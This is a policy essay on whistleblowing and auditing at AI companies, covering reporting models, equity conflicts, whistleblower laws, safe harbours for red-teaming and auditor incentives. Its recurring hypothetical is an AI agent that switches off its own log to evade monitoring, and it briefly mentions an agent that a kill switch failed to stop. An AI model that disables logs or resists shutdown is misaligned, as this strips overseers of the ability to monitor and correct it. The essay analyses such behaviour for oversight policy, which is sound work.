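Meta has taken a harder line with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who published a critical memoir in 2025. At Meta's request, an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The dispute concerns a memoir and a severance agreement, not AI safety findings. But Meta's AI staff can see what happened to her, and the interviews on workplace silence showed that people often learn to keep quiet from what happens to others.

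### People who were silenced and people who were overruled

Some AI company staff say their employer stopped them from finding or reporting a problem. Others say they could speak freely but that nothing changed. In the model of reporting described earlier, retaliation (a high q) holds back the first group, and futility (a low p) discourages the second. An anonymous hotline mainly helps with retaliation.

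Two former Meta researchers gave the clearest public account of a company silencing its staff. In September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had restricted research into harm to children who used its virtual reality products. Sattizahn described a visit to a family in Germany, where a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, his manager had the recording and written records of the teenager's statement deleted.

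Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they relied on a few documents chosen to create a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can approve a lot of research and still stop researchers from asking the most awkward questions.

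This testimony concerned virtual reality, but an AI developer could restrict research in the same way. If its lawyers stopped a safety team from testing whether an agent disables its log, there would be no finding to suppress. A hotline would help only if someone on the team thought a refused experiment was worth reporting.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in autumn 2026 after more than three years at the company and made a different complaint in *The Atlantic*. He described his colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). But he thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care and fixing problems only after they appeared. His examples included the break-in at Hugging Face and a more recent case in which an AI "kill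 switch" failed to stop an agent.

Robinson said he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but that the company's speed made this next to impossible. Neither Constantin nor Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* mentions any claim by him that OpenAI had silenced him. A better hotline would not have solved the problem he described, because OpenAI's leaders already knew about the incidents that worried him. OpenAI responded that it was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

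In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin. Somebody at OpenAI must have reported that unwelcome result, and the company acted on it. This doesn't refute Robinson's criticism of how OpenAI prepares for failures, but his essay shouldn't be read as a claim that bad news never gets through or is always ignored.

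*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within days of each other in February 2026 and warned publicly about AI's risks. Such resignations are ambiguous, because people who resign in protest may have tried to change things and failed, or may simply disagree with the company's strategy. People who raised a concern, saw it fixed and stayed have little reason to write about it publicly.

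Dismissals are harder to interpret, because the company and the employee usually disagree about the reason. For example, OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its information rules. Under OpenAI's speak-up policy, unauthorised disclosure to third parties is itself misconduct. An employee might tell an outside evaluator about a problem to help the evaluation, and the company might consider it a leak. Staff would face less risk if developers stated in advance what employees may tell an evaluator without asking first.

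AIWI has also studied six whistleblowers whose names are public, among them Timnit Gebru, who raised concerns about research on AI ethics at Google. All six tried internal channels first and later took their concerns outside, and in every case the company changed something. These people became known because the internal route had failed, so their cases don't show how often it fails. The companies may also have made some of the changes anyway.

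### What staff say in private

A survey could reach staff who neither resigned nor went public, but there is little evidence so far. The statement *Call on AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former AI company staff, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One insider was not well informed about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. This is a useful warning, because a well-written policy wouldn't solve that problem. But the statement was part of a campaign to make companies publish their policies, and it doesn't give the number of interviews, so it can't show how common the problem is.

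AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what would stop staff from speaking up, which channels they know about and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but has not announced a sample size or response rate.

The design protects respondents but weakens the results somewhat. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. AIWI checks that respondents work at these companies partly by asking questions that only an insider could answer. People with a grievance may be more likely to take part, while those who are most afraid may not trust any survey. If 80 of 200 respondents said they had kept a concern to themselves, and they answered truthfully, this would establish that at least 80 staff had done so, which is more than anyone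 can say now. It would not mean that 40% of all staff had.

Developers could get better figures by surveying a random sample of staff and having an outside body collect the answers. The Future of Life Institute suggests that each company have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its 2026 index lists no such survey for any of the nine companies it rated.

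### Shares in the employer

Many AI company employees receive a large part of their pay as shares or options, which can discourage them from reporting an unwelcome safety finding. The shares they own may lose value if the finding delays a launch, and they lose the shares they have not yet earned if the company dismisses them for raising it.

The model of reporting can include both. Suppose the engineer starts with the same estimates as the outside tester, so reporting has an expected benefit of 44 points and an expected harm of 30.

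Now suppose a delay would reduce the value of his shares by 20 points. He loses this only if his report succeeds, which he thinks has a 40% chance, so the expected benefit falls by 8 points to 36 and he still reports. But suppose he would also lose unearned shares worth 50 points if the company retaliated, and he thinks there is a 20% chance of that. The expected harm then rises by 10 points to 40 and he keeps quiet, although he would have reported if he had faced only one of these losses.

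His colleagues would lose money too. If he owns $3 million in shares and the delay lowers the price by 2%, he loses $60,000. If 2,000 colleagues own the same amount on average, they lose $120 million in total. He might be willing to lose his own $60,000 and still dread causing his colleagues' losses.

These incentives changed when Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors now set a price every trading day, so staff may see within hours what a published finding has cost them. Previously, they had to wait for the next funding round or private sale, by which time many other things would also have affected the price. A public market can also weaken the conflict of interest, because staff who are free to sell can move their money elsewhere and then have much less to lose from an unwelcome finding.

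However, safety staff may be unable to sell their shares when it would matter most. Companies that go public usually bar employees from selling for the first few months. After that, an employee who knows of a serious finding that investors don't know about generally can't legally sell until it is public, which gives the employee a reason to hope that the news is mild.

Developers could use cash instead of shares to pay the staff who judge whether a model is safe. The cash would need to be worth about as much as the shares, or safety work would become less attractive than other jobs at the company. This would remove only one source of bias, because an employee with no shares still has a salary, friends at the company and a respected job to lose. Pledging shares to charity doesn't fully solve the problem either, since someone who plans to give away $2 million in shares has an unselfish reason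 to want the share price to stay high.

It would be especially useful to remove shares from the pay of the few people who decide whether a finding is serious, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. An engineer who owns many shares can report a problem and leave others to judge it, but if the person judging it also owns many shares, the bias from owning them directly affects the decision.

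### What happens to hotlines at other companies

Other industries have used internal hotlines for decades. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by submitting reports of possible misconduct. At about a fifth of them, he met obstacles that would have hindered a real employee. A rating of the companies' written policies would not have revealed these obstacles.

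AI developers could run the same test cheaply. A board could hire someone to submit an invented safety concern to the Integrity Line or its equivalent, then record how long the company took to reply, whether the sender stayed anonymous, and whether the concern reached anyone who could delay a launch. The compliance team would need to know that such tests happen, but not when they will happen.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analyzed more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, the company whose platform Anthropic uses. Companies that received more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and to pay less in fines and settlements. In an earlier summary, Stubben and Welch associated a one-standard-deviation increase in reporting with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less paid in settlements over three years.

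The reports may have let managers fix problems before anyone sued. Alternatively, well-run companies could both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case the hotline itself might have had little effect. Either way, as in the hospital study, a large number of reports isn't necessarily a bad sign. A developer that publishes how many safety concerns it received should also say what it did about them, because otherwise a company that received two reports might look safer than one that received 200.

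Staff who report concerns internally can still face retaliation. AIWI cites figures that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. This doesn't mean that internal reporters usually suffer retaliation, since an employer can hardly punish someone for a complaint it doesn't know about, and 75% of the people in successful SEC cases had also reported internally first, according to AIWI. AIWI advises staff with a serious concern to consult an independent lawyer before they use an internal channel.

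Even people whose job is to report problems come under pressure not to. In *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Miller and Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Of these, 55% said they had been directed at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. The survey covered whole careers, so these figures don't show that half of all companies were suppressing findings at the time. They also don't measure how often the auditors complied.

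These auditors at least had professional standards to cite and, in many companies, could report directly to the board. Few staff at AI companies have similar support. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies and gave seven, including OpenAI's and Meta's, a score of zero for internal auditors' involvement.

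## Taking a concern outside the company

An engineer who has told his manager, used the hotline and watched the launch go ahead may have nobody left to tell inside the company. An external channel lets him take the concern to a regulator, a legislator or, in some cases, the public. Managers may also take an internal warning more seriously if they know it could be reported outside the company.

### How an outside route affects reporting inside

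Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the agent from switching off its log would delay the launch and cost the developer $20 million. If a regulator learned that the developer had known about the problem and launched anyway, fines and lost customers would cost the developer $100 million. Ignoring the engineer then saves the developer money, on average, if the chance that he goes to the regulator is below 20%. Executives might put that chance at 10% if he would probably lose his job for reporting. A law that protected him might raise it to 30%, making the expected loss $30 million, which is more than the fix would cost.

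The engineer would get his fix without contacting the regulator. He would also have more reason to speak to his manager, because his report would be more likely to change something (a higher p in the reporting model). An external channel may therefore be effective even if it receives few reports. But the developer could also respond by showing test results to fewer people, so fewer people would be able to spot a problem.

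Employers worry that an outside route encourages staff to bypass the company. A regulator might spend months on a fault that a manager would have fixed in an afternoon. Employers also worry about leaks, because AI developers have secrets that rivals or attackers would want.

There is little evidence on how often people skip the company, but it is fairly reassuring. According to the AIWI figure mentioned earlier, 75% of the people in successful cases at the SEC, the American financial regulator, had reported internally first, even though the SEC pays for tips and so gives people a reason to go straight to it. The SEC's rules encourage reporting internally first. If an employee does so and then contacts the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report, so he doesn't lose his place to someone who went to the SEC directly. An AI regulator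 could copy this rule. The 75% covers only successful cases, though, and people who tried the company first may have had better evidence.

Whether trade secrets leak depends largely on who receives the concern. Regulators can keep them confidential, but a newspaper has no duty to. Closing the official routes doesn't keep concerns inside the company. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI staff had warned of poorly supervised model tests, and that executives had brushed the warnings aside to keep launches on time.

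### A study of 30 whistleblowers

Beri's study, supervised by Mauricio Baker of RAND, looks in more detail at people who reported wrongdoing. Beri drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, using interviews and news reports to look for 58 details about it. Many were missing, so the study often gives ranges. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation and three more may have, a range of 57% to 67%.

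At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these were executives or mid-level employees. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

Half of the whistleblowers in the study first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. This looks worse for employers than the SEC figure, but 43% of the cases involved government bodies, several of them intelligence agencies, and cases become famous when somebody goes outside. The shift from inside to outside is better supported, because the study cites research that found the same pattern in less famous cases.

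At least 87% of the people who made these reports seemed to have a moral motive. A third also seemed to have a grudge, and 27% seemed to have a financial motive. A report can be true even if the person making it has a grudge, and a regulator that dismissed everyone with a grudge would have thrown out many of these cases.

Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. They all got it at first, but two later lost it. All four had also given their information to journalists or WikiLeaks. If people who want anonymity tend to go to the press, a regulator that accepted anonymous reports might receive some of the information that would otherwise leak. Four cases are far too few to establish this.

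Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). At least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half but helped those of at least 17%.

These figures can't show how risky it is for an ordinary employee to report a problem, because retaliation may be part of what made these people famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and employers punish 100 of them. If 20 of those 100 become famous, but only 15 of the other 900 do, a study of the famous ones would find retaliation in 57% of cases (20 of 35) when the true rate was 10%.

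The study also can't show what keeps people silent, because everyone in it spoke up. Many of them had feared retaliation, so fear doesn't always stop people, but how many others it stopped is unknown. Their moral motives don't explain who speaks up either, because a colleague who stayed silent may have cared just as much but had a mortgage to pay. Finding out why some people speak up and others don't would require comparing people who knew about the same problem and made different choices. Beri looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse to publish as data.

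The study includes almost no outside evaluators. Its two clear outsiders were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who challenged a Californian energy company. Neither had promised to keep the organisation's secrets in exchange for access.

### Paying people to report

Beri recommends paying AI whistleblowers, relying mainly on other people's research. Only four of the 30 people in the study had used a legal process that could have paid them. Wallmeier's review of experiments, which the study cites, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

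The SEC's whistleblower programme, the best-known model, pays people 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, if those penalties exceed $1 million. It recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That shows the programme brings in useful information, but some of the whistleblowers might have come forward without payment.

In the reporting model, a reward adds to the benefits of speaking up. After the developer in the invented case announced its launch date, the tester expected 24 points of benefit and 30 of harm from reporting, so she kept quiet. A 5% chance of a reward worth 140 points would add 7 points, raising the benefit to 31, and she would report.

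Her actual chances might be much worse. In 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people, fewer than one in 500. At those odds, the reward would have to be worth more than 3,000 points to change her mind. This ratio understates a serious insider's chances, since many tips are useless and most of the 47 will have reported in earlier years. But it still suggests that a reward that depends on a successful prosecution will do little to encourage someone with a worrying but uncertain test result to report it.

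Rewards also attract false tips. Beri argues that companies still have a reason to obey the law as long as false tips rarely lead to penalties. But sorting the tips takes staff, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 is much too small.

Another objection is that money could crowd out people's sense of duty. Wallmeier found conflicting experimental evidence on this. A separate study looked at 26 people who reported drug companies under a law that entitled them to a share of any money recovered. Their three leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism. People may prefer to give such answers, but the prospect of money evidently didn't stop this group from thinking about the case in moral terms.

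Fines under current AI safety law are too small to fund adequate whistleblower awards. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received 30% would get at most $300,000 for each one. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity when he refused to sign the company's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Beri suggests paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does unless the penalties are large.

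The study also suggests that auditors might not need the same reward, because finding problems is already their job. A stronger objection to paying evaluators is that the chance to earn millions by reporting a developer would give them a reason to exaggerate, and give developers a good reason to refuse them access.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

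The letter asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked them not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. Making public disclosure the last step partly addresses employers' worries about leaks.

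Companies could ignore these requests, but they can't ignore whistleblower laws in the same way. The table compares the main laws as of December 2026. The EU directive and New York's general law are older than the letter. SB 53 and the federal bill, which is not yet law, came after it.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or certain colleagues with power to investigate | A lawsuit, a court order against the employer, and legal fees |
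| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and self-employed contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and, in serious cases, punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer or an authority, including the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Interim relief and compensation under national law |
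| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law connected with AI, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security | A supervisor, certain colleagues, regulators, the US attorney general or Congress | Reinstatement, double lost pay with interest, and compensation |

The engineer and the tester from the invented case show how these laws would work. The engineer is assumed to work on the developer's safety team. The tester works for an outside evaluator and has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

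### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the engineer if assessing dangerous incidents is part of his job, but it might not cover a colleague on the product team who noticed the same three runs. That colleague would then have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report breaches of the law.

The engineer would then have to fit his concern into SB 53's definitions. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An agent that switched off its log in three of 400 coding tasks is a warning sign, but he would struggle to link it to a disaster on that scale.

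He would do better to report a breach of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so he could point to a promise in the framework that monitors will catch this behaviour. Developers must also tell the state when a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and materially raises catastrophic risk. His best argument would probably be about the developer's promises, even if he is worried about the agent.

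Under SB 53, a covered employee who was dismissed after reporting a concern would have to show that the report contributed to the decision. The developer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law also forbids developers to use contracts to stop covered employees from making these reports. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

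California's SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state, including a tester at an outside firm. But because she isn't the developer's employee, the law doesn't stop the developer from suing her for breaking her NDA or from ending her firm's access to its models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will place safety duties on large developers. It has no whistleblower protections of its own, so staff will depend on the state's general law. That law has an important advantage over California's because it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. An engineer in New York could report the log on that basis without predicting 50 deaths, though he would still have to show that the danger was substantial. He would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell his employer first,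 except in cases such as an imminent danger.

New York's law also covers self-employed contractors, such as a biologist the developer hires directly. It helps the tester much less, because it concerns what a worker's own employer does, and her employer is the evaluator, not the developer.

### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive is the only one of these laws that clearly covers people like the tester. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. Under the directive, cancelling a contract for services counts as retaliation, and people don't break a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

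Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it in any official EU language and remain anonymous, even when answering the office's questions.

Under the directive, a person can report to an authority without going to the company first. It protects public disclosure in fewer situations, such as when official reports have led to no appropriate action or the public is in imminent danger. If the employer later harms the person, it must prove that it had a reason other than the report or disclosure.

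The engineer and the tester would still need to point to a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that saw an agent disable its own log and never investigated might be breaching that duty, but one that investigated, wrote an assessment and decided to launch might not be, even if the engineer and the tester both thought the decision was reckless.

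Geography also limits the directive, because EU countries put it into effect through their own laws and courts. That can help an engineer in Dublin or a tester in Paris, but most leading developers and the best-known evaluators are in the United States or Britain. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model on sale in Europe, but he might find it hard to get a European court to restore his job in California. The tool's anonymity may be more useful to people like him than the directive's remedies.

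### The federal bill

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect AI workers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked fast-track attempts on two AI safety bills in September. One was probably a bill by Mark Warner, a Democrat, which is covered in Belmore's *Warner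 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Grassley's may have been the other, but it is unclear who, if anyone, objected to it.

To be protected under the bill, the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. He could tell a supervisor, a regulator or a member of Congress, and the developer could not use an NDA against him for doing so.

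But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that, unless the developer has broken a federal law or left its systems open to theft, the bill protects a report only if the developer failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. The engineer would have to establish both the danger and the poor response. If the developer had opened a ticket about the log and scheduled a fix for next year, it could argue that it had responded. Before reporting, he would have to judge whether a court would agree. Gitau and colleagues, who work for or with groups that campaign for stronger protections, want Congress to delete the phrase.

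The remedies would be generous but might leave out much of his pay. If he earned a salary of $400,000 and spent six months out of work, he would receive twice his lost salary, or $400,000, plus interest. Courts have not settled whether he could also recover shares he had not yet earned, which could be worth far more. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly and to forbid threats to a worker's immigration status.

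Proving why a company dismissed someone is hard under any of these laws. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help honest employees, but someone who expected to lose their job for poor work could also file a report to gain 90 days of protection.

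The bill as it stands would not cover the tester. It includes independent contractors, but she works for a separate organisation, which may have a partnership with the developer and no paid contract. Gitau and colleagues note that people in her position may see a developer report its results selectively or mislead a regulator. They suggest covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

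Congress has fixed a similar gap before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected staff of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders. The Labor Department read the law narrowly and dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

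That law may now matter for AI because Anthropic is now a public company, so its staff have some protection if they report that it misled investors about the safety of its models. An evaluator's staff might have some protection too, though mainly against their own employer. The SEC also forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. A separate federal law gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected breach of law. The tester could use both protections, but only if she suspected the developer had broken a law.

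Even a law that fully covered an outside evaluator would be hard to enforce against the most likely form of retaliation, which is that the developer doesn't invite her employer back. Gitau and colleagues would extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation whose contract lets it influence her work. A court could then order compensation for a cancelled contract, but it would be much harder to prove that the developer would otherwise have invited her employer to test next year's model. For evaluators, a right to speak to a regulator despite an NDA may therefore be more useful than a right to damages.

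Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gives it another chance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers as still negotiating over the defence bill's contents. A reintroduced bill could still pass after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, since three of the six original Senate sponsors were Democrats.

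Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state protections. It would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A version that one of the bill's authors was reworking in November would override only state laws that are less strict. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups asked Congress to pass Grassley's bill without replacing state protections, because a right to report violations of AI law is of little use when few such laws exist.

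### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

Some people who find dangerous flaws have no contract with the developer. A university researcher who tests a public chatbot may break its terms of service by asking it for dangerous information. The developer might close her account or threaten to sue. Whistleblower laws usually won't help her, because she didn't learn of the flaw through work for the company.

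Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts for this work. The second promise may matter more day to day, because a developer can suspend an account quickly and without going to court.

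Criminals can call themselves researchers, and a request for help with a pathogen looks the same whoever types it. To address this, the proposal would let independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, or give researchers an independent appeal after a suspension. If the developer alone decided who was acting in good faith, it could still remove critics it disliked.

A safe harbour protects the person who reports a flaw, but someone still has to receive the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for flaw reports, wider company programmes for receiving them, and a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. Software security already has similar arrangements. The centre would be particularly useful for AI because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.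 If a researcher told only one developer, other developers' customers would remain exposed.

Sharing a report of a flaw with several developers also makes it harder for any one of them to suppress, but it gives more people the details of a working attack. The centre would need to give developers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, with a deadline so that they couldn't delay indefinitely.

These proposals would not release the tester from her NDA, and outsiders can't examine a model before its release. But the proposals would make her silence less harmful to the public. Once the agent was on sale, a researcher with an ordinary account could run similar tasks, notice the agent switching off a log on the researcher's own computer, and report it to the shared centre without asking the developer's permission.

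## Required audits and checks on the auditors

The engineer and the tester each had to decide whether to speak up. A law can make disclosure depend less on such decisions by requiring the developer to hire an auditor, give it access and publish its report. The developer then can't avoid a bad report by declining the audit or by withdrawing quietly before publication, which companies in METR's 2026 pilot could do.

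A legal duty doesn't guarantee that reports appear. New York City's hiring law also requires audits, yet researchers could find reports from fewer than 5% of employers and couldn't tell which of the others the law covered. A law on AI developers can avoid this problem because it applies to a few very large companies. Illinois, for example, will publish a list of the developers registered under its AI safety law, so anyone will be able to see whose audit is missing.

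Even when the law requires an audit, the developer may be free to choose a lenient auditor, and the requirement can increase demand for lenient auditors. A developer that volunteers for an audit usually wants people to believe the result, so it has a reason to hire someone respected. If it only wants to satisfy the law, it has a reason to hire whichever qualified auditor will cause the least trouble.

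### When leniency pays

An auditor that cares only about money will gain from a lenient report if

G > sF

Here G is what the auditor gains by being lenient, such as the profit on future contracts. F is the penalty for a false report, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, and s is the chance that a back-check exposes the report as false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor would earn $200,000 in future profit by not reporting the agent that switched off its log. The regulator back-checks 30% of audits, and a back-check exposes a false report half the time, so s, the chance that a false report is caught, is 15%. If the penalty is $1 million, the auditor's expected loss is $150,000, which is less than it gains. The regulator could make the omission unprofitable by back-checking half of all audits, which would raise the expected loss to $250,000, or by raising the penalty to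 $1.5 million, which would raise it to $225,000.

This works if a back-check can show that a report was false, as the repeat measurements did in the Gujarat pollution trial. But suppose the auditor mentions the three runs and calls them "isolated and consistent with a logging fault". A back-checker who saw the agent switch off its log again would still have to show that no competent auditor could have believed that explanation. If the chance of showing this is only 2%, s falls to 0.6% and the penalty would have to exceed $33 million, which few evaluators could pay. If the developer has since replaced the model and nobody can repeat the test, s may be close to zero, and no realistic penalty would be enough.

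Heavy penalties also threaten honest auditors. If the agent switches off its log in three of every 400 runs, an auditor that runs it on only 100 tasks has a 47% chance of never seeing this. A regulator that punished every missed problem would therefore often punish auditors who were only unlucky. The regulator can instead check whether the auditor did enough work to justify its opinion, which is roughly how American financial regulation works.

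### Financial audit after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Act also made the board's audit committee, instead of management, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and required audit firms to replace the lead partner on each audit after five years.

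The Act's largest change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. Its inspectors visit the biggest audit firms every year, choose some of their audits and examine whether the auditor collected enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. The reform raised s and F but left G largely in place, because companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

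Some evidence suggests that inspection makes auditors more candid. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with ones it couldn't. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, both findings that clients don't want. The auditors worked in different countries, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

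Two decades after the reform, inspectors were still finding a lot of poor work. According to the PCAOB's summaries, auditors had not collected enough evidence for their opinion in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022, 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. A company's accounts can also be correct even if its auditor did too little to verify them. But the figures show that regular inspection and the threat of penalties don't ensure careful work.

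The audit firm KPMG also found a way to lower s. It hired former PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and improved the paperwork for those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $50 million in 2019. This risk would be greater for a regulator of AI auditors, because the field is small and the regulator's inspectors would probably have worked with the people they inspect.

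### Paying auditors to be vigilant

A government could also use rewards to influence auditors. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways to pay them when the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Under a bounty, the government pays an auditor only for catching an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour.

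The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. Auditors that invest catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while those that don't catch nobody but make one unit more profit. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to work safely, so they can do so always, never, or only when their auditor has invested. In the main example, skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast and so more likely to win the market, but it risks a disaster. A company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy whoever is doing better.

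Suppose the government offers 1.2 units and companies work safely only under a good auditor. With a bounty, the good auditor has nobody to catch, so it loses the unit it invested. The bad auditor also catches nobody but breaks even because it invested nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies stop working safely.

With vigilant incentives, the good auditor keeps its payment and ends up with 0.2 units. The bad auditor lets an unsafe company through, has to return the money and ends up with nothing, so auditors do better by investing. When Bova and colleagues ran the full model, bounties barely changed anyone's behaviour, while vigilant incentives led many auditors to invest. Some still didn't, partly because auditors could become complacent once companies were reliably safe.

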